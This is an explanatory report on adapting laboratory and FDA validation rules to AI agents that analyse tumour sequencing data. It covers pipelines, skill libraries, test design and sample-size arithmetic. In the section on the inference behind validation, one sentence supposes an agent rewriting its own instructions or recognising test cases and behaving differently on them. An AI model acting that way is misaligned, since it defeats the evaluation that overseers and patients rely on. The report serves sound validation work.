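# Using laboratory and pipeline validation rules to certify AI analysis agents

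## What laboratory validation does and what an analysis agent is

Laboratory validation means gathering evidence, before anyone relies on a test, that it performs well enough for its intended use. Cholesterol tests, water analyses and programs that search tumour DNA for mutations all undergo some form of it. The rules were developed for written procedures, fixed instruments and software that responds to the same input in the same way. Since about 2024, researchers have published a growing number of analysis agents, which are language models with tools and instructions that plan and carry out a data analysis from a request. An agent may take different steps for different samples and return different answers for the same sample. Some designs also let the agent change its own instructions or memory between jobs. A laboratory that wants to rely on an agent needs to know whether the existing rules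 still work for it and which of them need to change.

### Five sets of rules

In the United States, a laboratory generally needs a federal certificate to perform even one test on human samples for medical purposes. The Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) impose this requirement, according to *CLIA Certification*, a brochure from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS). Research laboratories that report no patient-specific results for diagnosis or treatment are exempt. For most tests beyond the simplest, government surveyors or one of seven CMS-approved private accreditation organisations must inspect the laboratory every two years. The government treats a privately accredited laboratory as meeting the applicable CLIA requirements, under the definitions in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations.

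The College of American Pathologists (CAP) is one of the seven. Laboratories join its programme voluntarily, and CAP's *Laboratory Accreditation Manual* (2023) describes a system of peer review. CAP revises its 21 *Accreditation Checklists* every year, and each covers one discipline.

ISO/IEC 17025 is an international standard for all testing and calibration laboratories, and ISO 15189 is its counterpart for medical laboratories. Both are voluntary. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) says the 2017 revision of 17025 shifted the emphasis from describing each task in a process to the results of the process. This makes it easier to accommodate an agent than under a rule that requires a written sequence of steps. The regimes also overlap, and A2LA, an American accreditation body, offers a single assessment for both CLIA and ISO 15189 accreditation.

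Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) applies more narrowly, to the non-clinical safety studies that regulators use to judge chemicals, pesticides and medicines. The European Commission (2002) describes it as a set of standard processes and conditions for planning, performing, recording and reporting these studies. GLP's rules on records are especially detailed. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, adopted its first GLP standard in 1981 so that regulators could accept safety data from another country without repeating the tests. According to the Government of Canada, OECD decisions since 1989 have also required member countries to monitor compliance by inspecting facilities and auditing studies.

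The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as part of a product. FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) covers software inside a medical device, software that is itself a device, and software that a manufacturer uses to make devices or run its quality system. FDA replaced the guidance's section on production and quality-system software in September 2025. The guidance is not binding, but it rests on a binding regulation, which incorporated the international standard ISO 13485 for device makers' quality systems in February 2026.

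| Regime | Who runs it | Does it bind by law? | What it approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIA | CMS, with two other US health agencies (CDC and FDA) | Yes, for laboratories that test human specimens for health purposes | A laboratory, through a two-year certificate |
| CAP accreditation | College of American Pathologists | No, though CMS accepts it as a route to a CLIA certificate | A laboratory |
| ISO/IEC 17025 (medical counterpart: ISO 15189) | ISO and IEC write the standard; accreditation bodies assess laboratories | No | A laboratory's competence in named kinds of work |
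| GLP | The OECD writes the principles; national authorities monitor compliance | Yes, where national law adopts the principles | Safety studies and the facilities that conduct them |
| FDA software validation | FDA | The regulation does; the guidance does not | A product: a device's software, or software used to make the device |

Only the FDA's rules treat software as a product. The other regimes assess the organisation or study that uses it, so their inspectors would assess a hospital's agent as part of a laboratory's test.

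### Validation, verification, accreditation and certification

CMS's *Verification of Performance Specifications* gives the example of a hospital laboratory that has always measured cholesterol on instrument A and now buys instrument B. The manufacturer has already validated instrument B by testing it and publishing figures for its accuracy, its precision and the range of values it can measure. ISO/IEC's *General requirements for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories* (2017) defines validation as verification in which the requirements are "adequate for an intended use". Its example is a procedure for measuring nitrogen in water, which a laboratory may also validate for measuring nitrogen in human serum. The new use needs its own evidence even though the procedure already exists.

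Before the laboratory reports a patient's result from instrument B, staff must run samples with known values and check that the results fall within the manufacturer's limits. They repeat samples on different days and with different operators to see how much the results vary. They also test samples with very high and very low values, and confirm that the manufacturer's normal range suits the hospital's own patients. This process, called verification, shows that an already validated method reaches its stated performance in this laboratory. CMS requires it for each instrument, even when a laboratory owns several of the same make and model.

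If the laboratory modifies instrument B or designs its own cholesterol test, verification is no longer enough. The CLIA rules in eCFR's *Analytic Systems* require the laboratory to establish the performance figures itself, which amounts to validation. A hospital that built its own analysis agent would be in the same position.

When CAP inspects the laboratory and accredits it for chemistry, CAP recognises that the laboratory's people and systems can do chemistry competently. The accreditation is not an approval of instrument B. Certification is a formal statement by an outside body that a product, system or person meets stated requirements, and the closest example here is FDA's clearance of instrument B. The laboratory's CLIA certificate, despite its name, is a licence to test.

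Software engineers use some of these words differently. In FDA's usage, verification shows that the output of each phase of software development meets that phase's requirements. Validation confirms that the software suits its users' needs and intended uses, and that its requirements "can be consistently fulfilled". Consistency is the difficult part of that definition for an agent to meet.

### A tumour sample in the same hospital

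Suppose the hospital laboratory asks an agent to turn the sequencing reads from a tumour into a list of variants, which cancer doctors use to choose treatment. Laboratories already do this work with pipelines and specialists.

*AVA* (Chin, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) explains why it is difficult to tell real mutations from artefacts, which are errors from the technical process. A sequencing machine turns a biopsy sample into millions of short stretches of DNA, called reads. A program then aligns each read to a reference genome, so that many reads cover each position. A position where some reads disagree with the reference is a variant, which may be a real mutation or an artefact. Laboratories summarise each variant by its depth, the number of reads that cover the position, and its variant allele frequency (VAF), the share of those reads that carry the variant. They then often apply a cutoff,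 for example a VAF above 10% and a depth above 20. If 16 of the 200 reads at a position carry a variant, its VAF is 8%, so a laboratory using this cutoff would discard it even if it were a real mutation.

Near the cutoff, real mutations and artefacts overlap, so a specialist opens the reads in a genome browser and judges each doubtful variant by eye. This is slow, and specialists often disagree. Many cancer drugs target a particular mutation, so an error in the list of mutations can delay treatment or misdirect it.

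The hospital's agent takes over choosing and configuring the programs that align reads and detect variants, and ruling on doubtful cases. CLIA applies because the results guide the care of individual patients. Laboratories already have to treat a pipeline as part of the test, and the Association for Molecular Pathology and CAP have a joint guideline on validating one. *The CLIAC Next Generation Sequencing (NGS) Workgroup Report* (Patel, 2024), which went to the US government's advisory committee on CLIA, calls pipelines "a critical component of the test system". The workgroup placed people who run the code on patient data under CLIA, and people who develop the code outside it. An agent that writes a new script in the middle of a patient's case is both developing code and running it on patient data.

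### The parts of an agent, and one request

A conventional pipeline runs a set of programs in a fixed order. Pham and Hy (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Bioinformatics through Function, Evidence, and Validation*, point out that pipeline software can execute an unsuitable analysis correctly, because it generally does not choose the analysis. They describe an agent as an extra layer of control that translates a biological aim into a plan, calls tools, inspects intermediate results and revises the plan when something fails. The typical failure therefore changes from correctly running the wrong pipeline to making a bad plan or misreading the evidence.

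An agent has five parts:

- The model is the language model that generates each decision.
- The instructions, usually a written prompt, set out the task and its limits.
- The tools are the programs and databases that the model can call.
- The memory holds what the agent keeps from earlier steps and, in some designs, from earlier cases.
- The computing environment is the machine on which the tools run, with its installed software and files.

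A change to any one of these can alter a result even if the other four stay as they were.

Chin and colleagues' system, AVA, has all five in a fairly simple form, as one of its cases shows. The variant was a G in place of an A on chromosome 2, supported by only four reads, too few for a threshold rule to accept. A coordinating agent started a sub-agent in a separate workspace and gave it the position, the two letters and access to the reads, but no hint of the right answer. The sub-agent first ran a ready-made program that extracts the features a specialist would inspect. The output showed that all four reads came from the same DNA strand, which can be a sign of an artefact. The sub-agent then wrote and ran a short script to test whether the aligner had misplaced the reads, which would leave other mismatches nearby. It found none, and the matched healthy sample did not contain the variant.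 The sub-agent concluded with medium confidence that the mutation was real, and gave a written justification. Its conclusion matched the reference answer.

No bioinformatician had put that script into a procedure. It rescued a real mutation, but this kind of freedom also allows errors. With another variant, AVA gave too much weight to two clean reads, dismissed a warning sign in the healthy sample and accepted an artefact as real.

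### Choosing steps, varying and self-modifying

A system can choose its steps at run time, give varying outputs, or modify itself, and it can have any one of these properties without the other two. People who discuss agents often confuse them.

A system chooses its steps at run time when the sequence of operations depends on what it finds in the sample. Ordinary software does this to a degree through branching, the ability to run alternative commands on different inputs, which the FDA identified in 2002 as a major cause of software's complexity. But a programmer wrote each of those branches, and AVA's sub-agent composed a step of its own.

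Designers can limit how much an agent decides. In *BaseCamp* (Bandara, Liang and colleagues, 2026), agents select and configure established sequencing tools, but the tools do all the sequence analysis. *RADAgent* (2026), a system for finding DNA markers across a genome, restricts its agents further. It splits the work into 16 bounded steps, each with its own sub-agent, and a separate program checks the files from each step and controls progress to the next. An agent that takes different steps for different patients could also, in principle, treat the same sample identically every time, provided the randomness in the model's output is switched off and the software and hardware stay the same.

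Running the same sample twice can show whether the output varies. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so two runs can differ even when the procedure leaves no choice of steps. In one experiment, Chin and colleagues gave a model the extracted features for 300 borderline variants and had it answer in a single pass, without tools or code. The procedure was the same each time, but the number of artefacts the model accepted as real varied over five runs, with a mean of 28.2 and a standard deviation of 3.0.

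Self-modification is a change that a system makes to its own memory, instructions, tools, code or weights and that affects later runs. It doesn't require a language model or randomness. For example, a pipeline might recalculate its VAF cutoff after each batch of variants that specialists have reviewed. It follows the same steps every day and, between updates, gives the same answer for the same sample, but by June it is no longer the pipeline that the laboratory tested in January. AVA does not modify itself, even though its verdicts vary and its sub-agents choose their own steps, because each sub-agent works on only one variant and nothing carries over to the next.

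### How far such agents are in use

As of 2026, there are many research prototypes of analysis agents but little sign of them in routine patient care. Pham and Hy catalogued 109 agents and related systems across biology and found only seven whose output had been tested prospectively in a new experiment or study. *Emerging Use of Agentic AI Systems Across Genomics and Transcriptomics Domains* is a review with a narrower scope and stricter inclusion criteria. Its reviewers screened 2,932 records, kept ten studies with a formal performance evaluation, and judged 80% of them to be at high risk of bias. No system had been validated outside the group that built it, and variant interpretation, which is close to the hospital's task, was among the neglected areas. Bandara and colleagues likewise call the use of agents in sequencing pipelines largely unexplored in practice. AVA has got as far as tests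 on stored patient data, where it averaged 82% accuracy on 56 variants from a Toronto children's hospital, compared with 62.5% for the best possible threshold. AI in genomics generally shows the same gap between research and care. At the workshop behind the National Academies' *Exploring Applications of AI in Genomics and Precision Health* (2026), the informatics researcher Melissa Haendel said that implementation in precision medicine "trails far behind the technology", for reasons more social and political than technical. A hospital that adopted an agent today would have to produce most of the evidence itself, because little is available from outside.

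### The inference behind validation

All such evidence relies on the same inference. The laboratory measures how well a system performs on cases with known answers, and concludes that it will perform about as well on patients whose answers nobody knows yet. The conclusion holds only if the patients' samples resemble the test cases and the system in use is the same, in the relevant respects, as the one the laboratory tested.

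Some changes to a validated procedure are more relevant than others. The cholesterol laboratory changes operators from day to day, and verification accounts for this by measuring how much results vary among them. The human specialists who now review doubtful tumour variants also vary. A change to the software is more serious. FDA holds that after any change, even a small one, the developer must re-establish the software's validation, and its recall records help explain why. Of 242 device recalls between 1992 and 1998 that FDA traced to software, 192 came from defects introduced by changes made after the software's release.

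An agent's behaviour in routine use can differ from its behaviour in testing in more ways than a pipeline's can. A new patient's data may lead the agent to take steps it never took in testing, or a second run on the same data may produce a different result. The supplier may replace the underlying model. The agent may rewrite its own instructions, or it may recognise test cases and handle them differently from routine ones. In each case the laboratory has to decide whether the difference is like a change of operator, whose effect repeated measurement can bound, or like a change of instrument, after which the earlier validation evidence no longer applies.

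## Fixed procedures and agents that choose their own steps

Laboratory rules rely on procedures being fixed, meaning that someone has set the steps and their order before the sample arrives. *Standards and Guidelines for Validating Next-Generation Sequencing Bioinformatics Pipelines* (Roy, Coldren and colleagues, 2018), the joint guideline of the Association for Molecular Pathology and CAP, defines a pipeline as algorithms "executed in a predefined sequence" to process sequencing data. The guideline covers the analysis from unaligned reads to a list of small variants, which specialists then interpret.

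A fixed procedure may branch, but its branches are written in advance, so the laboratory can test all of them before reporting a result. The laboratory cannot do this for an agent that chooses its own steps.

### What the pipeline guideline asks for

The group behind the guideline wanted to base its advice on published evidence, but only 14 of the 15,003 articles its search returned passed screening. The laboratories in those studies had validated their pipelines on anywhere from 5 to 297 samples and reported accuracy in very different ways. The group could not assign a level of evidence to any of its 17 recommendations, which rest on the members' experience and a majority vote. The group included a fixed order of steps in its starting definition, so the guideline offers no evidence that a fixed order makes results more accurate. Roy and colleagues also acknowledge that there may be alternatives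 to their recommendations.

Their first recommendation is that each laboratory validate its own pipeline, even if it bought the software. Most laboratories assemble a pipeline from academic and commercial programs, often one for alignment and another for detecting variants, and then adjust the settings. Each laboratory has to find out how well its own combination works by running samples with known variants through it.

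A qualified molecular professional must oversee this work and have the authority to reject the results. That person may ask a programmer to review an algorithm but remains responsible for the whole analysis. Validation can start only after the laboratory has finished designing and tuning the pipeline.

Test conditions must also match routine use. Roy and colleagues find it unacceptable for a laboratory to validate its pipeline on a small server connected to the sequencing machine and then move it to the institution's data centre, because the hardware, operating system and network all differ. They also require an appropriate level of revalidation for any change to the order of the steps or to even one line of code.

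Validation has to cover every component of the pipeline. A qualified professional and the laboratory director must review and approve each one, including any that an outside company runs on its own computers.

### What FDA asks for

FDA puts less weight on the order of steps and more on written requirements. Its 2002 *General Principles* states that a developer cannot complete validation without a written specification of what the software must do. Developers usually state these requirements in terms of function. For example, the hospital's agent might be required to "report every single-letter mutation present in at least 5% of reads, wherever the depth is 200 or more". This requirement doesn't specify an aligner or a filter, so an agent could in principle meet it with different steps for each patient.

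The harder problem for an agent is that FDA doesn't consider testing sufficient on its own. Most software is too complex to test exhaustively, and FDA warns against trying to "test quality into" code after it is written. It says developers should also inspect the code, review the design and control the whole development process, so that fewer defects enter the code. All of this requires the code to exist before the software is used. If an agent writes a script halfway through a patient's case, nobody can inspect it beforehand unless the run stops and waits for a reviewer.

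The 2002 guidance remains current except for its section on production and quality-system software. FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026), which replaced a September 2025 version, now covers that subject. It explicitly covers artificial intelligence tools, but only those used in production or in the quality system. For software that is part of a device, FDA still refers developers to the 2002 guidance. An agent sold to hospitals for reading tumour samples would probably count as device software, so the newer and more flexible guidance would not apply to it.

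FDA's reasoning is still useful to a laboratory. The manufacturer first considers how each software function could foreseeably fail and whether that failure would compromise safety. The greater the risk, the more evidence the manufacturer needs. In one of FDA's examples, a program orders manufacturing materials and a qualified person checks them before use, so the risk is intermediate. If the program also does the checking, the risk is high. By the same reasoning, an agent that discards doubtful tumour variants on its own needs much stronger evidence than one whose rejections a specialist reviews.

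The 2026 guidance also accepts unscripted testing, in which testers work without step-by-step instructions. In exploratory testing, for example, the tester sets objectives with pass or fail criteria and then devises tests along the way, drawing on experience of how software tends to break. FDA suggests scripted or mixed testing for high-risk functions, though it notes that unscripted testing may sometimes suit them better. This freedom applies to the tester, not to an agent being tested. The software must still perform as intended, and the tester must still record any failures and conclude whether the software is acceptable for its intended use.

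### A different pipeline for each tumour

Suppose that on Monday the hospital's agent receives a fresh biopsy with clean data. It picks a standard aligner, a program to detect variants and a VAF cutoff of 5%. On Tuesday it receives an old sample stored in paraffin, with degraded DNA. It finds many suspicious mismatches, so it switches to another detection program, adds a filter and raises the cutoff to 10%. A bioinformatician might defend either set of choices, but a mutation with a VAF of 8% would pass Monday's cutoff and fail Tuesday's.

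Roy and colleagues are especially strict about such filters because a filter hides variants from the specialist who reads the results. They want the laboratory to show that the filter hides only variants that meet "strict predefined criteria". If the agent sets the cutoff after looking at the sample, the criteria are not predefined.

The requirement to approve each component fails for a similar reason. If the agent can choose among three aligners, four detection programs, five sets of filters and three cutoffs, it can build 180 different pipelines. With considerable work, the laboratory director could approve all 15 components and have a computer run the same test samples through all 180 combinations. But if the agent can also write its own scripts, the director cannot approve every component in advance, because the agent can always create new ones.

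The order of steps also matters because an early choice affects everything after it. *GeneBench-Pro*, a set of 129 analysis problems centred on genomics, consists largely of choices where a plausible but wrong option changes the rest of the analysis. An agent that gets the first choice wrong may carry out every later step correctly and still produce a well-organised but incorrect list of mutations.

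The hospital can still follow parts of the guideline by doing its own validation, putting a qualified person in charge and testing under realistic conditions. But it cannot wait to validate until the design is complete, because the agent continues to design its analysis with every patient.

### A test for run-time choice

A laboratory that buys a system advertised as an agent may not know whether it really chooses its own steps. Corpas, Guio and Fatumo (2026), in *Agentic genomics*, propose a definition with four conditions, all of which a system must meet:

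- It makes decisions during the analysis and doesn't merely follow a workflow that someone specified earlier.
- It works within a library of validated operations, which they call skills, and doesn't write code from scratch.
- It evaluates intermediate results and changes its approach in response, including by repairing its own errors.
- The researcher directs it in ordinary language.

The second condition is unusual because it makes a safety measure part of the definition. It would exclude AVA, whose sub-agents write scripts for individual variants. It is also hard to reconcile with the paper's own selection of systems, since one of the four that Corpas and colleagues survey is AutoBA, an agent that generates and runs its own code.

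They also offer an empirical test. The tester gives a system the same input twice but interferes on the second run, for example by making one of its tools return an error. A system that carries on exactly as before is not agentic. In their illustration, the index file that the aligner needs to search the reference genome is in the wrong format, so the aligner rejects it. The agent diagnoses the problem, rebuilds the index and resumes without help.

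Corpas and colleagues say this perturbation test separates run-time decisions from prewritten branching, but it can only rule out run-time decisions, not confirm them. A pipeline could pass because a programmer had written a rule to rebuild the index whenever the aligner rejects it. To tell the two apart, the tester would have to cause problems that no programmer had planned for, and someone outside the company that built the system would struggle to identify them.

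Another weakness of the one test they ran is that it doesn't show whether the system chooses its own steps. In June 2026 they gave a skill from a library called ClawBio an empty file, a file with no genetic data and a file containing only comments. The skill stopped with an error message each time, and it produced a full report from a valid file. This is a good safety result because it shows that the developers fixed a dangerous bug in an earlier version, which had responded to an empty file by reporting that everything was normal, with recommended doses for 51 drugs. But the test changed the input and not an intermediate result, and an ordinary file check would stop in the same way.

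The paper sets out three tiers of evidence and rates ClawBio and three other systems against them. It declares that Corpas created and maintains ClawBio.

| Tier | Intended for | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Research grade | Exploring hypotheses | Basic software tests, including empty and malformed files; a researcher reviews every output |
| Benchmarked | Publishable analyses | All of the above, plus measured performance on public reference data, with confidence intervals and known failures |
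| Clinical grade | Patient care | All of the above, plus validation at independent sites, fixed software versions, full audit trails, regulatory review and compliance with CLIA and CAP rules |

The paper places all four systems in the research tier, though it describes two, CellAtria and Bio-Copilot, as approaching the benchmarked tier. None had published the multi-site evidence that clinical use would require. Corpas's interest in ClawBio doesn't seem to have inflated its rating, but it is more of a concern for the paper's general argument that skill libraries are the way to make agents reliable, since ClawBio is a skill library.

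The tiers grade individual skills but not whether the agent picks the right one, which a hospital also needs to know. When an agent selects a pipeline, Corpas and colleagues want the laboratory to "validate the selected configuration". That is feasible if the agent selects once. If it makes a new selection for each tumour, every patient would have to wait for the laboratory to validate a configuration before it could issue a report.

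### Freezing a pipeline that the agent wrote

The simplest solution is to use the agent as a developer. The hospital gives it sample data and asks for a pipeline, staff review the code, and the laboratory then locks the pipeline and validates it as it would any other. The agent is not involved in patients' cases. Every recommendation in the AMP/CAP guideline applies again, because the guideline doesn't depend on who wrote the code.

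FDA's 2026 guidance contains a partial precedent for agents that write pipelines. It describes a manufacturer whose programmers use a debugger, a tool for finding faults in code, while writing a quality-system program. They remove all traces of the debugger before the program goes into use. FDA does not apply the quality-system requirements to the debugger and recommends only that the manufacturer find the least burdensome way to ensure that it works. The agent is also absent when its pipeline runs, but it makes the design decisions itself, whereas a debugger helps a person write code.

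For that reason, the laboratory shouldn't rely on testing alone. According to Corpas and colleagues, evaluations of AutoBA found that some of its pipelines left out critical steps or used tools unsuited to the data. Testing with samples that have known variants would expose many such faults, but it would miss a fault that affects only a rare kind of variant if the test set contained no variants of that kind. Somebody competent therefore also needs to read the code, which is fixed in a frozen pipeline.

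By freezing its pipeline, the hospital gives up the ability to adapt the analysis to individual cases. A frozen pipeline would have discarded the chromosome 2 mutation that AVA recovered with its own script. The hospital could regain part of this benefit by adding useful scripts to the next version of the pipeline, but this would not help the patients whose samples prompted them. Such cases are probably not rare. *GenoMAS* (2025), which describes a system of agents for analysing gene activity, notes that deviations from standard pipelines remain common even in large biomedical consortia. The hospital would therefore still need specialists for samples that don't fit the pipeline.

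### Restricting the agent to validated modules

A second possibility is for the laboratory to validate each module for a stated range of inputs, and for the agent to choose only which of these modules to run and in what order. CellAtria, a system from the drug company AstraZeneca for measuring gene activity in single cells, works broadly like this. Its developers had the language model call existing tools, and deliberately put reproducibility ahead of flexibility.

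Developers often call such modules skills, but they use the word for two different things. For Corpas and colleagues, a skill is a package with its own code, settings, tests and written specification. The *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent whose skills are closer to guidance notes. They set out the assumptions, methods and expected outputs of an analysis, and the agent then writes the code. A laboratory can validate a package as a component, but with guidance notes it can validate only what the agent does after reading them, which may vary.

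ClawBio provides the best-known test of how much a written specification helps. The test used a task from pharmacogenomics, which predicts a patient's response to drugs from their genes. A language model had to use the patient's genetic variants to name the phenotype, such as unusually slow breakdown of a certain drug. *The Future of Biology Is Agentic* (Personal Genomics Zone, 2026) summarises a seminar in which Corpas presented results for eight models and 1,728 evaluations. The models averaged 92.4% accuracy without the specification and 100% with it.

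The 100% figure calls for some caution because it comes from a short description on Corpas's own podcast, which gives no methods. The same description mentions a "6 of 7 lethal-error gap" that closed only after the developers built population-aware data into the skill, but it doesn't explain how they counted the seven. Apparently, a model could get every phenotype right and still make errors that might kill a patient.

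Corpas, Iacoangeli and colleagues (2026) later enlarged the test in *AgenticGenomics*. They released data from nine models on 110 synthetic cases, which were based on published prescribing guidelines and contained no patient data. They compared models working unaided, models that could look up the guideline text and models bound by a written specification. Under each condition, each model attempted each case three times in each of three population settings, for a total of 26,730 evaluations.

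A June 2026 preprint reports a revised version with eight models, five configurations and 13,200 attempted evaluations. Corpas summarises it on a web page, *What Is Agentic Genomics?*, with findings that are more informative than the original percentages. Models were highly accurate when they had structured, versioned, expert-written rules. Access to the guidelines as ordinary prose did not have the same effect, and it increased the number of potentially lethal errors in cases where a patient must not receive a drug at all.

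Having a program rather than the model apply the rules made no difference to accuracy, but it made the results deterministic and let the system decline explicitly when it had no answer. It also confined each error to a single step, which would help a laboratory trace it.

Most of the remaining errors arose where the model had to interpret raw input. Given only a list of variants, the strongest model named a gene version for 93.4% of inputs but was correct on only 39.6% of them. With the conventional program's table of definitions, its accuracy rose to 96.7%. The summary states that none of this is clinical validation, which would also need real patient data, unusual inputs, comparison with human experts and agreement across several sites.

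This approach may help less with tumours. In pharmacogenomics, experts have already written rules that link a genotype to a recommendation, so a model given the rules mostly has to follow them, but nobody has a comparable rulebook for doubtful tumour variants. The seminar's figures also cover a single skill that the testers had already selected, so they don't show whether an agent would pick the right skill from a menu. *Emerging Use of Agentic AI Systems Across Genomics and Transcriptomics Domains* gives the general idea some support. It found that structural constraints reduced systems' dependence on the particular language model more than upgrading the model did, though most of the studies behind that finding were weak.

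Valid modules can also fail in combination. The human reference genome exists in more than one version, and the same position has different coordinates in each. Corpas and colleagues point out that an agent might chain two tools designed for different versions. The output would pass every format check but put the mutations in the wrong places, even though each tool works correctly on its own. An agent may also apply a valid module to the wrong kind of data, for example by using a detection program calibrated on short reads to analyze a sample with long reads. To prevent this, the laboratory has to specify what each module accepts and have the software reject anything else. It also has to test the agent's selections, because validating each module separately doesn't cover them.

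The agent can then do only what its modules allow. *GenoMAS* criticises most current agent systems for this limitation, arguing that they combine existing tools within fixed templates, whereas real research depends on writing and revising code. The limitation may be acceptable for a hospital, which can refer samples that no module suits to a specialist and validate each new module before using it.

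### Validating the agent as a whole

The most ambitious solution is to validate the agent itself as a system that generates procedures, rather than approve each step. The laboratory runs the whole agent on many samples with known answers, under the conditions of routine use, and measures how often it gets from the reads to the correct list of mutations.

Laboratories already do something like this when they can't inspect how a product works. Roy and colleagues note that instrument makers supply pipelines whose full details are unknown, and that a laboratory which sends its data to an outside analysis service must evaluate that service's performance for its own intended use. But Roy and colleagues also want a professional to review every component, including the external ones. Because a laboratory cannot approve scripts the agent has yet to write, it could keep that rule by redefining the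 components as the agent's five parts, from the model to the computing environment. It can review these in advance because they all exist before the first patient's sample arrives.

*Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) describes a test of an agent's final answers. The developers of the ClinGeX agent assembled 223 cases from expert-curated databases. The tasks involved interpreting variants and judging their relevance to disease or treatment. The developers counted an answer as correct only if it agreed with every required part of the reference answer, whatever steps the agent had taken. A hospital would need an equivalent test that starts from raw reads.

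It should also choose cases that make the agent take different routes, such as degraded DNA, very low sequencing depth, a tool that crashes, or a file in the wrong format. FDA's exploratory testing is a reasonable model because testers can set a clear objective for each case without knowing in advance which steps the agent will take. The number of cases is also a problem, because the AMP/CAP guideline's minimum of 59 variants of each type assumes a fixed pipeline. An agent that takes many routes may take some of them only once or twice in a test of that size.

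Checks during routine use can catch some errors that testing misses. *The next paradigm in bioinformatics*, a review of multi-agent systems, proposes automatic checks at three points. Before a tool runs, software would confirm that the data meet the tool's requirements, such as a minimum sample size. During the analysis, it would compare the agent's claims with citable sources, and before release, it would test whether the conclusion holds under small changes. Because people write these rules in advance, a laboratory could validate the checks as fixed procedures even though the agent chooses its own steps.

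Bioinfoysis already has simpler safeguards. Its developers call the agent's plan a "scaffold rather than a frozen workflow" because the agent may revise steps it hasn't started. It may not rewrite finished steps. Before accepting a step, the system checks that the files the agent reports exist and that its conclusions rest on a computation it carried out. These checks would catch an invented result but not an unsuitable filter, which produces real files and real numbers.

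This approach keeps the agent's full flexibility, but the laboratory knows less about each individual case. Bioinfoysis answered 82.4% of the questions correctly on BixBench, a set of realistic problems in computational biology. A laboratory can use such a figure to estimate an expected error rate, but not to identify which patient's result is wrong. With a free agent, the weakness may lie in a script that ran only once. A frozen pipeline also has an error rate, but every patient's sample goes through steps that the laboratory has tested, so staff can investigate a known weakness and warn doctors about it.

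The hospital can use different repairs for different parts of the analysis. Alignment and the first search for variants are routine, and a frozen pipeline handles them well. The case for an agent is strongest with the doubtful variants that remain, and AVA already divides the work roughly this way. If the hospital did the same, it would have to validate the agent on doubtful variants alone, because almost any agent would look accurate on a test set full of easy ones.

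## Performance figures and how many test cases they need

The hospital must have figures for how well its agent performs before it can report patients' results from it. The CLIA rule 42 CFR 493.1253 lists what a laboratory has to measure but doesn't set a number of samples. CMS leaves that number to the laboratory director and the technical consultant or supervisor. For sequencing tests, the AMP/CAP guidelines give a short formula for it, which is the source of the minimum of 59 variants of each type.

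### What CLIA requires a laboratory to measure

A laboratory that uses an FDA-cleared test unmodified, as with the cholesterol instrument, only has to verify the manufacturer's figures for accuracy, precision, reportable range and normal values. For a modified or in-house test, such as the hospital's agent, it must establish these figures itself, along with analytical sensitivity and analytical specificity. The eCFR text adds any other characteristic "required for test performance", which could cover a great deal in an agent. In *MV*, an older guide to the regulations, Ehrmeyer counts four experiments for an unmodified test and seven for a modified or in-house one.

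The AMP/CAP guideline on sequencing panels for cancer (Jennings et al., 2017) explains what the CLIA terms mean for a sequencing test. The table shows what they mean for the hospital's agent, and then for an agent that a doctor asks to "find anything in this tumour that might affect treatment".

| Characteristic | For a list of tumour variants | For the open-ended request |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The share of real variants that the agent reports, and the share of reported variants that are real | Unclear, because nobody has a complete list of the right findings |
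| Precision | How closely the lists agree when the agent analyses one sample repeatedly | Usable only with a rule for when two reports agree |
| Reportable range | The genes, variant types and VAFs for which the laboratory may report results | No clear meaning, because the request has no limits |
| Reference interval (normal values) | The variants that count as benign | No clear meaning |
| Analytical sensitivity | The lowest VAF at which the agent reliably finds a variant | No clear meaning unless the request names something to detect |
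| Analytical specificity | Whether the pigment melanin, repetitive DNA or another interference misleads the agent | Partly usable, since testers can plant misleading material |

Measuring accuracy takes two figures because either one alone is easy to inflate. Jennings and colleagues describe a test that finds all 90 real variants in a sample but also reports 10 false ones, so it finds 100% of the real variants but only 90% of its reports are correct. An agent that accepted every doubtful variant would also find all the real ones. The share of correct reports depends on the mix of artefacts and mutations, so the hospital has to test its agent on both, in roughly the mix that patients' samples contain.

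Testers can still score answers to an open-ended request. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) describes using rubrics, or marking schemes, for questions with many correct answers. It advises evaluators to check any automatic grader against human judgements on a representative sample. A rubric can show that a report is sensible and well supported, but it can't show how many important findings the agent missed unless somebody has already listed them all.

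### Where the number 59 comes from

If an agent gets a proportion P of all cases right and the cases are independent, its chance of getting n right in a row is Pⁿ. An agent that is right 90% of the time has a 12% chance of getting through 20 cases without an error. Jennings and colleagues use this calculation to warn laboratory directors against relying on 20 samples, since a perfect score on 20 doesn't rule out a reliability of only 90%.

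The laboratory wants enough cases that an agent with a reliability of only P would rarely pass. If CL is the confidence level, the chance of such a lucky pass must be no more than 1 − CL:

Pⁿ ≤ 1 − CL

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n ln(P) ≤ ln(1 − CL). Because ln(P) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality, and the smallest acceptable number of cases is:

n = ln(1 − CL) / ln(P), rounded up

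For 95% confidence in 95% reliability, the laboratory divides ln(0.05) by ln(0.95), which is −2.996 / −0.0513, or 58.4, so it needs 59 cases with no failure. The rule of three is a shortcut for 95% confidence, in which the laboratory divides 3 by the error rate it will tolerate. This gives 60 cases for an error rate of 5% and 300 for 1%.

If the laboratory is willing to accept one failure, it has to add the chance of exactly one failure to the chance of none:

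Pⁿ + n(1 − P)Pⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 1 − CL

At 95% confidence and 95% reliability, the smallest n that satisfies this is 93.

| Reliability to show, with 95% confidence | Cases needed with no failure | Cases needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Sample sizes near the top of the table are realistic for a diagnostic laboratory. *Implementation of an ISO 15189 accredited next generation sequencing service* describes a laboratory that validated a test for tumour mutations in blood with 60 assays. Finding 299 doubtful variants with trustworthy answers would be a large project for one hospital, and finding 2,995 is probably more than it could manage. AVA's more basic problem is that its average accuracy of 82% is well short of 95%.

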